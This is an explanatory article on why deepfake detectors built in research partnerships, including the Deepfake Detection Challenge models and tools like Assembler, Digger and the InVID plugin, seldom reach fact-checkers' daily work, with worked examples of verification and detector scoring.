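# Why detection tools built in research partnerships rarely reach working verifiers

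## What do media verifiers do, and what would a detector add?

Media verifiers are people whose job includes checking whether an image, video or sound recording shows what people claim it shows. They may be fact-checkers, journalists or human rights investigators. Part of their work now involves deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that someone has generated or altered with AI to look or sound real. Researchers have responded by building detectors, programs that score how likely it is that AI generated or altered a media file.

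Since 2019, much of this research has been done in partnerships, in which researchers build a tool with or for companies, funders or newsrooms outside their own institution. These have included a public competition, the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, and many publicly funded projects. Yet few of the resulting tools are used daily by their intended users.

Solopova (2025), in *From Trust to Truth*, interviewed fact-checkers, AI developers and officials in Germany and Ukraine. Of the older tools built in research partnerships, the media teams mentioned only InVID, a browser extension for checking online images and videos, when describing their toolkits. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, had helped build InVID but was one of the few respondents not to mention it. It had also spent three or four years on Digger, a deepfake detection project, but was still not satisfied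 enough with the result to make it a full part of its routine.

An earlier study, *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers* (Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022), found much the same in the Nordic countries. The researchers started from an inventory of 133 available tools and interviewed 19 people. Of the 17 who did or managed daily checking, 12 named CrowdTangle (Facebook's service for monitoring social media), seven named TinEye (an image search engine), five named InVID, and one named Deepware (a deepfake scanner).

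Both studies are small, and people who list their tools from memory leave some out. The Nordic interviews date from early 2022, before AI-made images became common. But lack of need is a poor explanation for the pattern in the later study, and the need is growing. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the UK fact-checking charity suspected AI in four of the checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025.

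### One video at a fact-checking desk

Verifiers cannot check everything, so they start by choosing which claims to check. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large UK news organisation. One news editor considered how far a claim had spread, how much harm it could do, and whether publishing a correction would only make it better known.

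A video from October 2026 is typical of the many that verifiers handle. On 8 October an attack on Riyadh's King Khalid International Airport destroyed a Saudia airliner, and an account on X posted what it called new footage of the moment of the strike. A day later, the US fact-checking site Lead Stories documented the checks that followed in *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026).

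News searches found coverage from around the world, with pictures of smoke and the wrecked plane but none of the missile arriving. This was only grounds for suspicion, since a genuine new video would also be missing from earlier coverage. A photograph from The Telegraph gave stronger evidence, because the terminal's roofline and the distance from the plane to the building both differed from those in the video. Playing the clip at half speed revealed other faults. A small white service vehicle went flat in the blast and shrank as it tumbled across the tarmac, and it had picked up a yellow front from a lift that overlapped it in the frame.

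Lead Stories also used Google Lens for a reverse image search. The user submits a picture, such as a frame from a video, and gets back pages where the same or a similar picture has appeared. Solopova found this to be among the most used applications in the teams she interviewed, probably because an earlier copy can settle a case by itself. In November 2026 people shared a video of red lights in the sky as footage of a drone incident at a US air base in Suffolk. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) reported that the video was older than the incident.

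Verifiers settle other cases by telephone, and Dierickx and colleagues found that no tool had replaced phone calls and email. In *Holding the Line*, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Confirming that the photograph was real would not establish whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile, as the caption claimed, so reporters at The New York Times asked experts. Schellmann and colleagues call checking that the photograph is real "authentication" and reserve "verification" for checking the caption's claim. A verifier's job normally includes both.

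The desk then has to publish its reasons. At Full Fact, at least three people work on each piece, and the reviewer does almost as much work as the writer because the reviewer rebuilds the evidence from scratch. Staff told Procter and colleagues that they want readers to see the evidence and make up their own minds.

### Where a detector's answer enters

Lead Stories ran the airliner video through five detection tools: Hive Moderation, Sightengine, TruthScan, OpenAI's Verify and Google's SynthID Detector, which looks for an invisible watermark that Google's AI generators put into their output. None returned a strong signal. Lead Stories noted that the video might still have been made with AI, but it had enough other evidence to call the footage fabricated without settling that question. Within a week, Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) labelled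 as AI a clip of a missile hitting a plane at the same airport, quite possibly the same clip.

Six weeks later the tools did much better. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) checked a clip that seemed to show a Riyadh skyscraper after another real attack. Hive put the likelihood of AI-generated content at 99.4%, and SynthID found Google's watermark. Apart from a search that found no established outlet distributing the clip, the verdict rested on those two results. So at least one working desk does use detectors. But the tools in both checks are companies' own products, which makes the absence of the partnership tools more puzzling.

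A watermark is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Verifiers have more trouble confirming that a picture is real, because the absence of any signal is only weak evidence. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how tools caught a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support by its watermark. Days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability of it, but none could prove the photograph authentic.

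Scores are also hard to use in a published argument, because few readers could explain how Hive arrived at 99.4%, whereas any reader can compare two rooflines. Reporters told Schellmann and colleagues that a 70% confidence rating does not help them, partly because they cannot explain where the number comes from. A data scientist at Full Fact had made a similar point to Procter and colleagues about fact-checking software in general, saying that fact-checkers want extracts, quotations and links rather than evidence reduced to a number.

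Some files, however, give a verifier almost no other evidence. In January 2024 a recording spread on Twitter in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in a private conversation. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) discusses what local reporters could have done. An audio recording of a private conversation has no skyline to match and no second camera angle, and if it is new, there is no earlier copy to find. The principal denied making the remarks, but someone who had made them might have done the same. Death threats followed. The police needed two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish that a disgruntled employee had made the recording with voice-cloning software.

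A reliable detector would add the most here, but detectors have been weak in this area. CJR concluded from the research available in early 2025 that a reporter had little hope of finding a dependable tool for such a clip. Deutsche Welle ran its own rigorous tests and told Solopova that audio tools were not reliable enough for fact-checking.

### How a detector is made and scored

The reason lies partly in how developers make these programs. They collect files and label each one real or fake. A model, usually a neural network, takes in a file and outputs a number, say between 0 and 1. To train it, the developers run the labelled files through the model and adjust its internal settings a little each time, so that fakes come to get higher numbers than real files. Nobody specifies what the model should look for, so it can use any feature that separates the real files from the fakes, whether that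 is a badly drawn ear or the compression of one particular camera app. The developers then test the model on labelled files they kept out of training.

Suppose a test has two fake clips, which score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real clips, which score 0.6 and 0.2. To turn these scores into a yes or no, the user needs a threshold, the score above which a file counts as fake. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the fake that scored 0.4, a false negative, and flags the real clip that scored 0.6, a false positive. It flags one of the two real clips, so the false positive rate is 50%. A threshold of 0.7 would clear that real clip but still miss the fake, and a threshold of 0.3 would catch both fakes but still flag the real clip. In a newsroom, a false negative can lead an editor to publish a forgery, and a false positive can lead an editor to discard real footage of an attack.

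Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. The four clips make four pairs of one fake and one real clip, and the fake scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. How far to believe a single "fake" result also depends on how common fakes are among the files a desk checks.

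All these figures describe performance on test files. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. A detector trained on face swaps in sharp studio video may be useless on a blurred copy of a burning building. Ukrainian fact-checkers told Solopova that tools did reasonably well on original images and much worse on screenshots. A 2023 review that CJR cites found the same pattern in audio detection, with impressive results on familiar kinds of data and a sharp drop on unfamiliar ones. Solopova concludes from the interviews that the tools manage the easy cases, which a person could check with little effort anyway, and are almost no help with the hard ones.

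### "AI-made" and "misleading" are different findings

Much misleading media is made without AI. A cheapfake is media made misleading by simple means, such as cropping, slowing down or a false caption. Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn’t from Israel flight attack incident* (2026) covers a video that combined pictures of one flight with the sound from a 2022 turbulence video. False context is simpler still, because the file is untouched and only the caption is false, as in Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026). A perfect detector would correctly give the fire video a low score, which a hurried user might take as support for the caption.

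CJR also warns of the reverse, where a reporter could dismiss a genuine photograph as fake because someone had corrected its colours with AI software and a detector labelled it partly artificial. Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026) examines videos shared after further attacks on the airport, which included three of the four possible combinations.

| | Misleading | Not misleading |
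|---|---|---|
| AI made or altered it | AI-generated clip shared as the Riyadh attacks | News photograph with AI colour correction |
| No AI involved | Old footage of Dubai airport shared as Riyadh | Genuine video of the Riyadh attacks |

A detector can at best tell a fact-checker whether an item was made with AI, but the fact-checker still has to work out whether it is false or misleading. AI-made falsehoods also vary in degree. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, Full Fact looked at 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items and judged that 94 created a substantively false or misleading understanding, while 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

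Most of the fact-checks counted below fall outside the top row, so a deepfake detector could not have done them. In *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, 210 of 1,361 fact-checking articles, or 15%, dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content. The figure for December 2025, a record at the time, was 252 of 1,605 (EDMO, 2026). The share is higher at Full Fact, at nearly a quarter of everything it checks (*What's the harm?*, 2026). Many published checks concern a politician's statistics or some other claim with no media file, so the share among suspicious images and videos alone is probably larger.

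### What it means to reach a verifier

Builders and newsrooms can disagree about whether a tool has succeeded simply because they mean different things by its reaching users. There are at least four meanings:

1. Published code. Anyone may download the program, though a newsroom needs somebody who can install and run it. Only four of the 19 people whom Dierickx and colleagues interviewed had programming skills.
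2. Trial access. The developers let verifiers test a working version, often while the project is still running. One fact-checking manager in the Nordic study, a composite of several interviewees, gets about twenty requests a year to test somebody's tool.
3. Occasional use. Verifiers turn to the tool in some real cases, perhaps for a second opinion when other checks have stalled.
4. Routine use. A desk runs the tool as a normal step whenever a suitable file comes in, as many desks do with reverse image search.

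Interviews and surveys often fail to distinguish the last two, since a person who names a tool may use it every morning or twice a year. The gap between trial access and routine use is easier to see. Deutsche Welle was a partner in Digger and could try the tool as it developed, but after three or four years its fact-checkers still could not fully make it part of their routine.

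## What did the Deepfake Detection Challenge produce?

The Deepfake Detection Challenge brought substantial money and expertise to detection research. Facebook launched it in September 2019 with Microsoft, academics from eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, news organisations and civil society groups. Amazon Web Services gave $1 million in cloud computing credits, according to VentureBeat. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, hosted the contest, which offered another $1 million in prizes. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models by the deadline in March 2020.

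Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, said on the company's technology site that people were using advances in AI research to make deepfakes, but researchers were not spending time on detecting them, and a contest would give researchers a stronger incentive to do so. He told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, that deepfakes were not yet a big issue on Facebook but the company wanted to be prepared.

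### What the contestants had to detect

Training a detector takes far more deepfakes than researchers had at the time, so Facebook made its own. It commissioned videos of 3,426 paid actors in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, and the actors agreed to let a program alter their faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) puts the final training set at 119,154 ten-second clips, slightly more than the 115,000 Facebook announced. In 100,000 of the clips, one actor's face replaced another's.

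Facebook made most of the swaps with an autoencoder, a program that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. A single encoder compressed both actors' faces, and a separate decoder rebuilt each actor's face. The encoder learned what the two sets of pictures had in common, such as pose and lighting. Passing the first actor's face through the encoder and then through the second actor's decoder produced the second actor's face in the first actor's pose. This was a sensible choice for 2019, because most deepfakes then in circulation came from software of this kind.

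The challenge had two test sets. The public one had 4,000 clips, half of them fake, of people who did not appear in the training data. Contestants could not see these clips, but Kaggle published a ranking based on them during the contest. The hidden test set, which decided the prizes, had 10,000 clips, also half fake. Half of the 10,000 were new clips of the paid actors, and the rest came from the internet. Facebook also included makeup tutorials and paintings, which might confuse a detector, and altered many of the clips with blur, lower resolution, moving text or a dog-face filter.

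Although large, the dataset labeled only face-swapped clips as fake. Facebook had also converted the voices in some clips, but those with real faces were labeled real. A model trained on these labels would not have helped with the Pikesville recording, nor with the burning airliner, since most of the models began by finding a face.

### How Facebook scored the models

Facebook ranked the models by log loss, which rewards a model for putting a high probability on the right answer and punishes confident mistakes. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to "fake", its penalty for one clip is

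- −ln(*p*) if the clip is fake
- −ln(1 − *p*) if the clip is real

where ln is the natural logarithm. The model's score is its average penalty over all the clips, so lower is better. Giving 0.9 to a fake clip costs 0.105. Giving 0.9 to a real clip costs 2.303, and giving it 0.99 costs 4.605. A model that answers 0.5 every time pays ln 2 on every clip and scores 0.693 without looking at a single video.

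Two models can therefore make the same number of mistakes and get different scores. If both classify nine clips in ten correctly, a model that always assigns 90% probability to its answer scores 0.325, while one that always assigns 99% scores 0.470.

Dolhansky and colleagues considered log loss suitable when experts have already selected the videos and want the model's score as one more piece of evidence, which is close to a verifier's situation. On a platform that scans every upload, however, fakes are so rare that even a very accurate model will flag more real videos than fake ones. The researchers also calculated a measure that accounted for this, but its values were very small and noisy, so they did not use it for the ranking.

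### Good on actors, poor on internet videos

Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won with a log loss of 0.428. About 40% of the submissions scored worse than answering 50% for every video. Facebook's own researchers, who were ineligible for prizes, also entered, but their final model had run-time problems on the hidden test and was not ranked. Dolhansky and colleagues report separate scores for the two halves of the hidden test, and Facebook lists the winners' earlier places in the public ranking.

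| Team | Whole hidden test | Clips of actors | Internet videos | Public ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 | 4th |
| WM | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 | 37th |
| NtechLab | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 | 6th |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 | 10th |
| The Medics | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 | 17th |
| Always answering 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | – |

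All five winning models did well on the videos of actors. On internet videos, four of them barely beat giving the same answer for every video, and NtechLab's model did worse than that. NtechLab's model had the best score of the five on the actor videos, so scores on those videos were a poor guide to choosing among the leading models. The order of the winners probably means little anyway, since the scores for first and fifth place differ by less than 0.01.

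Some of what the models learned still carried over to internet videos, where the best AUC was 0.734, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. A model can rank videos moderately well and still have a bad log loss if it makes wrong predictions with too much confidence. When the threshold was so high that Seferbekov's model caught only a tenth of the fake internet videos, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. When the threshold was low enough to catch nine tenths of them, 54% of the flagged videos were fake, about the same as if it had flagged every video.

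### What the 65% measured

Most accounts of the contest describe a fall from about 82% on the public test to 65% on the hidden one, but they disagree about what the percentages measure. Facebook called them accuracy on its results page, but in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) it called the same two numbers average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fakes above real clips. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020), in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, took the 65% to be the share of fakes that the top model caught.

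All three labels for the 65% figure are probably wrong. The dataset paper never mentions 65%, but the winner's log loss on Facebook's leaderboard is 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches Facebook's published figure of 65.18%. A match to four digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so somebody seems to have turned the log loss back into a probability. The best average precision on internet videos alone was 0.753, so 0.65 would be an oddly low average precision for a test in which half the clips were much easier. The figure is also unlikely to be the share of fakes caught, because that share depends on a threshold and log loss does not use one.

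The 65.18% figure describes a model that assigns a probability of 65.18% to the right answer for every clip. With a threshold of 50%, that model would classify every clip correctly. The winning model made some mistakes, but its accuracy was probably well above 65%, since it did very well on half the clips and somewhat better than chance on the rest.

By the same arithmetic, almost the whole fall came from videos that Facebook had not made itself. The 82.56% belonged to the leader of the public ranking, whose model did not go on to win, and corresponds to a log loss of about 0.192. Seferbekov's score on the actors in the hidden test converts to 82.0%, so new faces and filters did little to lower the score. The score on internet videos converts to 51.7%, against 50% for the constant answer. Later tests on real media have found similar falls.

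### The dispute over outside data

Two other teams ranked ahead of Seferbekov until Facebook removed their entries. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) quotes Facebook's explanation that both had used outside data the rules did not allow. The provisional winner, the team All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence permits commercial use and from a public set of Flickr photographs.

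The rules allowed outside data if it was free to all contestants and the team had posted it on the contest forum. All Faces Are Real said it had met both conditions. According to the team, Facebook then relied on a separate rule about documenting winning entries and asked for permission from the people in the pictures, whom the team could not identify. Other contestants had also found the rules unclear. Seferbekov had asked on the forum about using YouTube videos and waited three months without an answer. All Faces Are Real was disqualified from the prize but still appears on the final leaderboard, in seventh place with a score of 0.445.

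Facebook had good reason to care about consent, having paid thousands of actors to get it. But the hidden test contained a lot of internet footage, which the official training data lacked. Verifiers also work mostly on footage of people who never agreed to be in a dataset. Contest organizers who require everyone's consent will struggle to offer training data that resembles this footage.

### What became of the winning models

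The winners published their code, as the contest required Seferbekov to do, and Dolhansky and colleagues link to all five programs. Facebook did not adopt them. Schroepfer told Kahn that its engineers would probably borrow ideas from the winner but would not run the same software, partly because people could study it and learn to trick it. Five months later, Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) described the company's own detector, which was already in use on the platform. The detector combined eight neural networks of the type that all five winners had used, and Facebook had trained it on the contest's videos.

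Other groups did put the winning models into tools. IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, built one called FakeFinder. It did so because it believed that contests produce models that do well on fixed datasets, while users need something they can operate and understand. IQT Labs had planned to include all five winners and its own contest entry.

*DeepFake-o-meter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offered the first- and second-placed models to anyone with a web browser. Users uploaded a video with one person in it, chose from 11 detectors and received the results by email. *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 detectors for the rebuilt site, and neither of those two models is among them. In 115 days in 2024, 445 users submitted 4,091 tasks to the site, although the figures do not show how many of the users were verifiers. In January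 2026 the University at Buffalo, which runs the site, announced that AFP's fact-checkers had used it on a deepfake video.

One winning model may have come closer to being used by fact-checkers through Deepware, the scanner that one of the Nordic fact-checkers mentioned in 2022. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) lists that model, Seferbekov's, among the four detectors Deepware ran. It is unclear whether Deepware already included it when the fact-checker used the scanner, but Deepware had also trained its own model on the contest's videos.

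The contest's videos were used more widely than its models. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors at AFP and Deutsche Welle, describes a detector from a Greek research institute. The researchers trained four of its five networks on the contest's data, using a technique that Seferbekov had helped to develop after the contest. They then built the service into Truly Media, an application for verifiers, and into the successor to InVID, where only approved users could open it.

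The service also inherited the contest's narrow idea of a deepfake. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested it on four kinds of altered face, using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on fake and real clips so that guessing gives 50%. The service scored 78% and 86% on two kinds of face swap, but 58% and 59% on two methods that change a person's expression but not their identity. The researchers attributed the low scores to the lack of such fakes in their training data.

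No newsroom appears to have regularly used any of the winning models in its checks. The models' code was published, and for a year or two other people's websites offered trial access to them.

### Was it supposed to produce a tool?

It may be unfair to judge a contest by this standard. Schroepfer told Engadget that the point was to take the industry from "zero to one" by establishing a basic ability to detect deepfakes. The first entries had been no better than guessing, and the models had improved greatly within months. He also told VentureBeat that a reasonably good baseline for others to build on probably mattered more at that stage than whether attackers could defeat it.

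As a research project, the contest did much of what Schroepfer wanted. It drew thousands of people to a neglected problem, and several groups went on to use its data. The hidden test also gave an unusually accurate picture of how well the models worked. If Facebook had tested them only on videos of its own actors, the winners would have looked ready for use.

Some of the people involved in the contest wanted more than research. The Partnership on AI had set up a steering committee with members from Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times, First Draft (which worked on misinformation), WITNESS (a human rights group that works with video) and XPRIZE. On the day the contest opened, Leibowicz (2019) reported in *On AI & Media Integrity* that the committee had helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard and the rules on access to the models. The committee also thought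 the models might go into verification tools for journalists and fact-checkers, and it planned to explore this in the following months. But the contest had no stage in which anyone would build and maintain such a tool.

### Six questions for tool builders

Before the winners were known, Leibowicz (2020) summed up the committee's conclusions in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*: journalists, fact-checkers and others outside the largest technology companies needed more access to detection tools, people making malicious fakes had to be kept from getting the tools, and the tools' design had to reflect how people use them.

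In May 2020 the Partnership held a series of workshops with about 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology and media forensics. Leibowicz and colleagues drew six questions from the discussions for anyone building a detection tool:

1. How accurate is it in real use? They thought that existing models might help a platform choose videos for human review, but were not accurate enough to decide about a particular video.
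2. How well does it resist attack? One expert thought that anyone with unlimited access to a detector could build a generator to fool it in a day.
3. Who gets access, and why? Attackers can study a public tool, while a private one does little for most verifiers.
4. Can it detect cheapfakes and misleading context as well as deepfakes? A video of troops with altered weather, for instance, could mislead people about when the troops had moved.
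5. How does it explain its results? Users may not know what to do with a probability, or with two models that disagree. Participants agreed that one kind of explanation was clearly useful, which was a verified copy of the original.
6. How does it fit into the rest of the work? A detector gives one signal, and a person still has to judge whether the item misleads anyone.

The contest's ranking covered only the first question. Facebook took up the second after the judging, when teams from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to trick the winning models. The committee had discussed access and favoured a delay before the winners released their code. The last three questions depend on what verifiers need and how they work, which can't be learned by running a program on 10,000 clips.

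The participants also agreed on six next steps. Only one, a standard interface that would let any tool add a new model quickly, was about getting new detectors to users faster. The Partnership on AI suggested starting with the contest's models, since they already shared an interface. DeepFake-o-meter did something similar within a year. The other five steps were a clearer picture of who the attackers were, research on explaining results to different audiences, a shared collection of known fakes, training for journalists, and better tools for tracing where a video came from. Among the tracing tools, participants particularly wanted a reverse video search, which would extend a method verifiers already used for images.

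### Did later contests give verifiers more say?

Verifiers had some influence on the scoring of Facebook's contest, through the steering committee, and they started the discussion of what should follow it. They had much less influence over the data. Facebook says it consulted experts at eight universities to make sure the contest met researchers' needs.

The UK government has since run its own Deepfake Detection Challenge. Its leaders include the Home Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works with industry. Identity Week reported in 2025 that 150 people had attended and proposed "challenge statements" about how to improve existing tools. This gave participants a say in defining the problem, which Facebook had settled before its contest opened. But the harms Identity Week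 mentions are child sexual abuse, stolen identities and election fraud, which suggests that the main users would be police and government departments.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest closer to Facebook's, with 337 participants and 57 final submissions. The organisers tested the detectors on files they had degraded in ways participants did not know in advance. Teams had 24 hours to run their models on unlabelled files, and the organisers then scored the best models on a further private set in case any team had trained on the test files. Testing on degraded files comes closer to addressing Ukrainian fact-checkers' complaint that tools fail on screenshots. But researchers seem to have chosen the degradations and the scoring, and the contest ended, like Facebook's, with a ranking of models.

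On this evidence, news organisations had a clearer role in the 2019 contest than in either of its successors. But they did not choose the videos, which determined what the models learned to detect.

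## Which partnership tools reached newsrooms?

The winners of Facebook's contest released code that newsrooms could download. Other partnerships set out to give verifiers a finished tool. Of the older tools from these partnerships, the media teams that Solopova interviewed in Germany and Ukraine named only InVID as part of their toolkits.

Most of the news organisations had worked with researchers at universities or companies, often with public money. Solopova found that in many of these projects, few of the tools originally proposed made it into the final product and the fact-checkers' daily work, and the fact-checkers did not seem to know what stage the development had reached. VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, stalled at an earlier stage. It tried several times to define a task for an AI program, starting from its own database of propaganda fact-checks, but realised that it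 could not name one it was ready to hand over.

### How accurate would a tool have to be?

Solopova also asked 13 people what minimum accuracy they would require of a tool. Fact-checkers answered for trying to build it into their routine, developers for offering it to a client, and officials for using it in a government system that monitors online information.

| Average minimum accuracy | Germany | Ukraine |
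|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 93.3% | 70% |
| AI developers | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| Government (one person each) | 70% | 95% |

Developers and fact-checkers in the same country had similar standards for how well a tool should perform. Their averages are no more than four percentage points apart within each country, while the gap between the countries is about 20 points. Lower standards among developers therefore seem unlikely to explain why so few tools caught on.

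These averages come from only 11 respondents in four groups, or about three per group, excluding the two officials. The German fact-checkers' answers had a standard deviation of 9.42, which fits three people answering 80%, 100% and 100%. If so, two of the three wanted a tool that never makes a mistake, which no detector can offer. In conversation, the German teams were more flexible. They thought about 80% could be enough for monitoring disinformation, where finding even some of the misleading material helps, but they wanted a much higher figure for detecting manipulated audio.

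Solopova then asked people to rate 16 uses of AI in fact-checking on a scale borrowed from the EU's AI Act, from 1 (unacceptable risk) to 4 (minimal risk). They rated reverse image search among the two safest uses, with an average of 3.5. German fact-checkers rated the detection of image manipulation between 1.5 and 1.7. The distinction is reasonable, because a detector's mistake is harder to notice before publication. A search that finds nothing takes a minute or two, and one that finds something leads to a page the verifier can open and read.

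Solopova warns that the sample is too small to draw conclusions about differences between the groups. The Ukrainian developers worked at a start-up and the German ones at a single university, so the difference between the countries may be due to their jobs. The finding about toolkits is more reliable because it does not depend on averages, but it covers only two countries. Some projects were also unfinished. One of them, news-polygraph, was still running in 2026. It is a German platform for recognising manipulated media, and Deutsche Welle is one of its partners.

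### Tools that stopped at a trial

Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, launched a tool called Assembler in February 2020. Jared Cohen, then Jigsaw's chief executive, said a small number of news and fact-checking organisations were testing it in their newsrooms, including the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), Animal Político, Code for Africa, Le Monde's fact-checking team and Rappler. Engadget (2020) reported that Jigsaw would offer Assembler only to journalists and fact-checkers.

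Assembler combined detectors from the University of Maryland, the University of Naples Federico II and the University of California, Berkeley. Each was designed to detect one kind of manipulation, such as a change in brightness or the repeated patterns left by copying one part of a picture over another. Jigsaw added a detector for faces made with StyleGAN, a program that generates portraits of people who do not exist. It also built a model that combined the signals from all the detectors. According to Cohen, this model was more accurate on average than any single detector.

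Jigsaw reported that testers in the trial often had to check kinds of image that were scarce in the detectors' training data, such as screenshots of screenshots, shrunken versions of large pictures, and JPEG files converted to PNG. Many were small pictures from social media and messaging apps, while the detectors generally worked better on files in their original format and quality. Testers also wanted to know which detector was good for which kind of manipulation, so Jigsaw began to redesign the interface.

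Jigsaw dealt with small pictures by using TinEye, a reverse image search engine, to look for larger or better copies for the detectors to analyse. This was a sensible fix, but it made the detectors depend on a method that verifiers could already use without them. A search that finds a better copy may well find the original too, leaving the detectors little to add.

When Assembler launched, MIT Technology Review pointed out that it did not cover video and was separate from the platforms where doctored images usually spread. Jigsaw does not appear to have announced when or why it ended the project. Whether any testers kept using the tool after the trial is also undocumented. Two of the participants, AFP and the Naples researchers, later worked together on vera.ai, an EU project that built new detectors for journalists.

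Microsoft's Video Authenticator left even less of a record. Microsoft announced the program in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election. It estimated how likely it was that a photo or video had been artificially manipulated. Microsoft's *New steps to combat disinformation* explains that news outlets and political campaigns could at first get it only through Reality Defender 2020, an initiative of the AI Foundation in San Francisco, which was to guide them through the limits and ethical problems of deepfake detection. This arrangement answered two questions that the Partnership on AI's workshops had raised that May: who should get access to a detector, and how users should interpret its results.

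There seems to be no record of how many newsrooms received Video Authenticator or what became of it after the election. By the 2024 elections, Microsoft was offering newsrooms a different kind of tool. In its reply to US Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft described a pilot that let campaigns, election authorities and selected news organisations attach "content credentials", or information about a file's authenticity, to their own material. Credentials can help a broadcaster show that its own footage is genuine, but not check a stranger's video that arrives without them.

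Digger is better documented because one of its users described the result. Deutsche Welle worked on it with Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and Athens Technology Center, a Greek software company. After three or four years, Deutsche Welle was dissatisfied with Digger. It praised the performance of another detector, TrueMedia, on generated and manipulated images, so it cannot have been refusing to use detectors in general. Solopova does not record exactly what was wrong with Digger. Deutsche Welle's wider complaint about image detectors was that they gave probabilities when fact-checkers needed concrete evidence.

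The work may still have been useful. Fraunhofer, Athens Technology Center and Deutsche Welle worked together again on the vera.ai project, where they added a synthetic speech detector to Truly Media, the verification platform that Deutsche Welle and Athens Technology Center co-own.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for many detectors through its Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme. In March 2024 it announced a catalogue of the programme's open-source tools for researchers and industry. The catalogue is only published code, though a company could build a newsroom product from it.

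DeFake began with researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who designed a detector for journalists and watched them try it. Trial sessions like these can show whether journalists understand a tool, but not whether a newsroom keeps using it after the researchers leave.

### What the InVID plugin does

The tool that Solopova's respondents called InVID is now the InVID-WeVerify-vera.ai Verification Plugin, a free Chrome extension named after the three EU projects that paid for it. Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) describe it as a kind of Swiss army knife in *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms*.

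The plugin's best-known tool lets verifiers search for a video by dividing it into scenes and extracting still images, called keyframes, to represent each one. The verifier can then right-click a keyframe to run a reverse image search on it. The plugin had offered this feature since 2017, and it comes close to the reverse video search that participants in the Partnership on AI's workshops asked for.

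A newer version also picks out faces and text, such as shop names, number plates and the registration numbers of planes and boats, which can help establish where the video was filmed. Keyframes can also expose a forgery directly. In a doctored video of Volodymyr Zelensky stumbling as he got out of a car, one keyframe showed that part of his arm had briefly vanished. When AI-generated videos became common in 2025, fact-checkers used the keyframes to look for such faults and to run single frames through Google's watermark detector. One video they checked this way supposedly showed the wreck of a Rafale fighter jet after a clash between India and Pakistan.

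Other tools magnify part of a picture, read the information stored in a file, such as the date and camera, or look for signs of editing. An assistant suggests which tool to use on a given page, and a link opens a database of about 190,000 claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed. Simple tools such as the magnifier run inside the browser. Tools that need more computing power, including keyframe extraction and deepfake detection, send the file or link to servers run by the research partners.

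The plugin began in July 2017 as part of the InVID project, which ran from 2016 to 2018. WeVerify then added the database, the assistant and social network analysis, and vera.ai added most of the AI detectors between September 2022 and September 2025. AFP Medialab's *Fake news debunker by InVID & WeVerify*, the plugin's page in Google's store, credits AFP's research unit with every version and the scientific partners with the underlying web services. Research groups could therefore replace a model when they had a better one, while AFP decided what users would see.

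### How many people use it?

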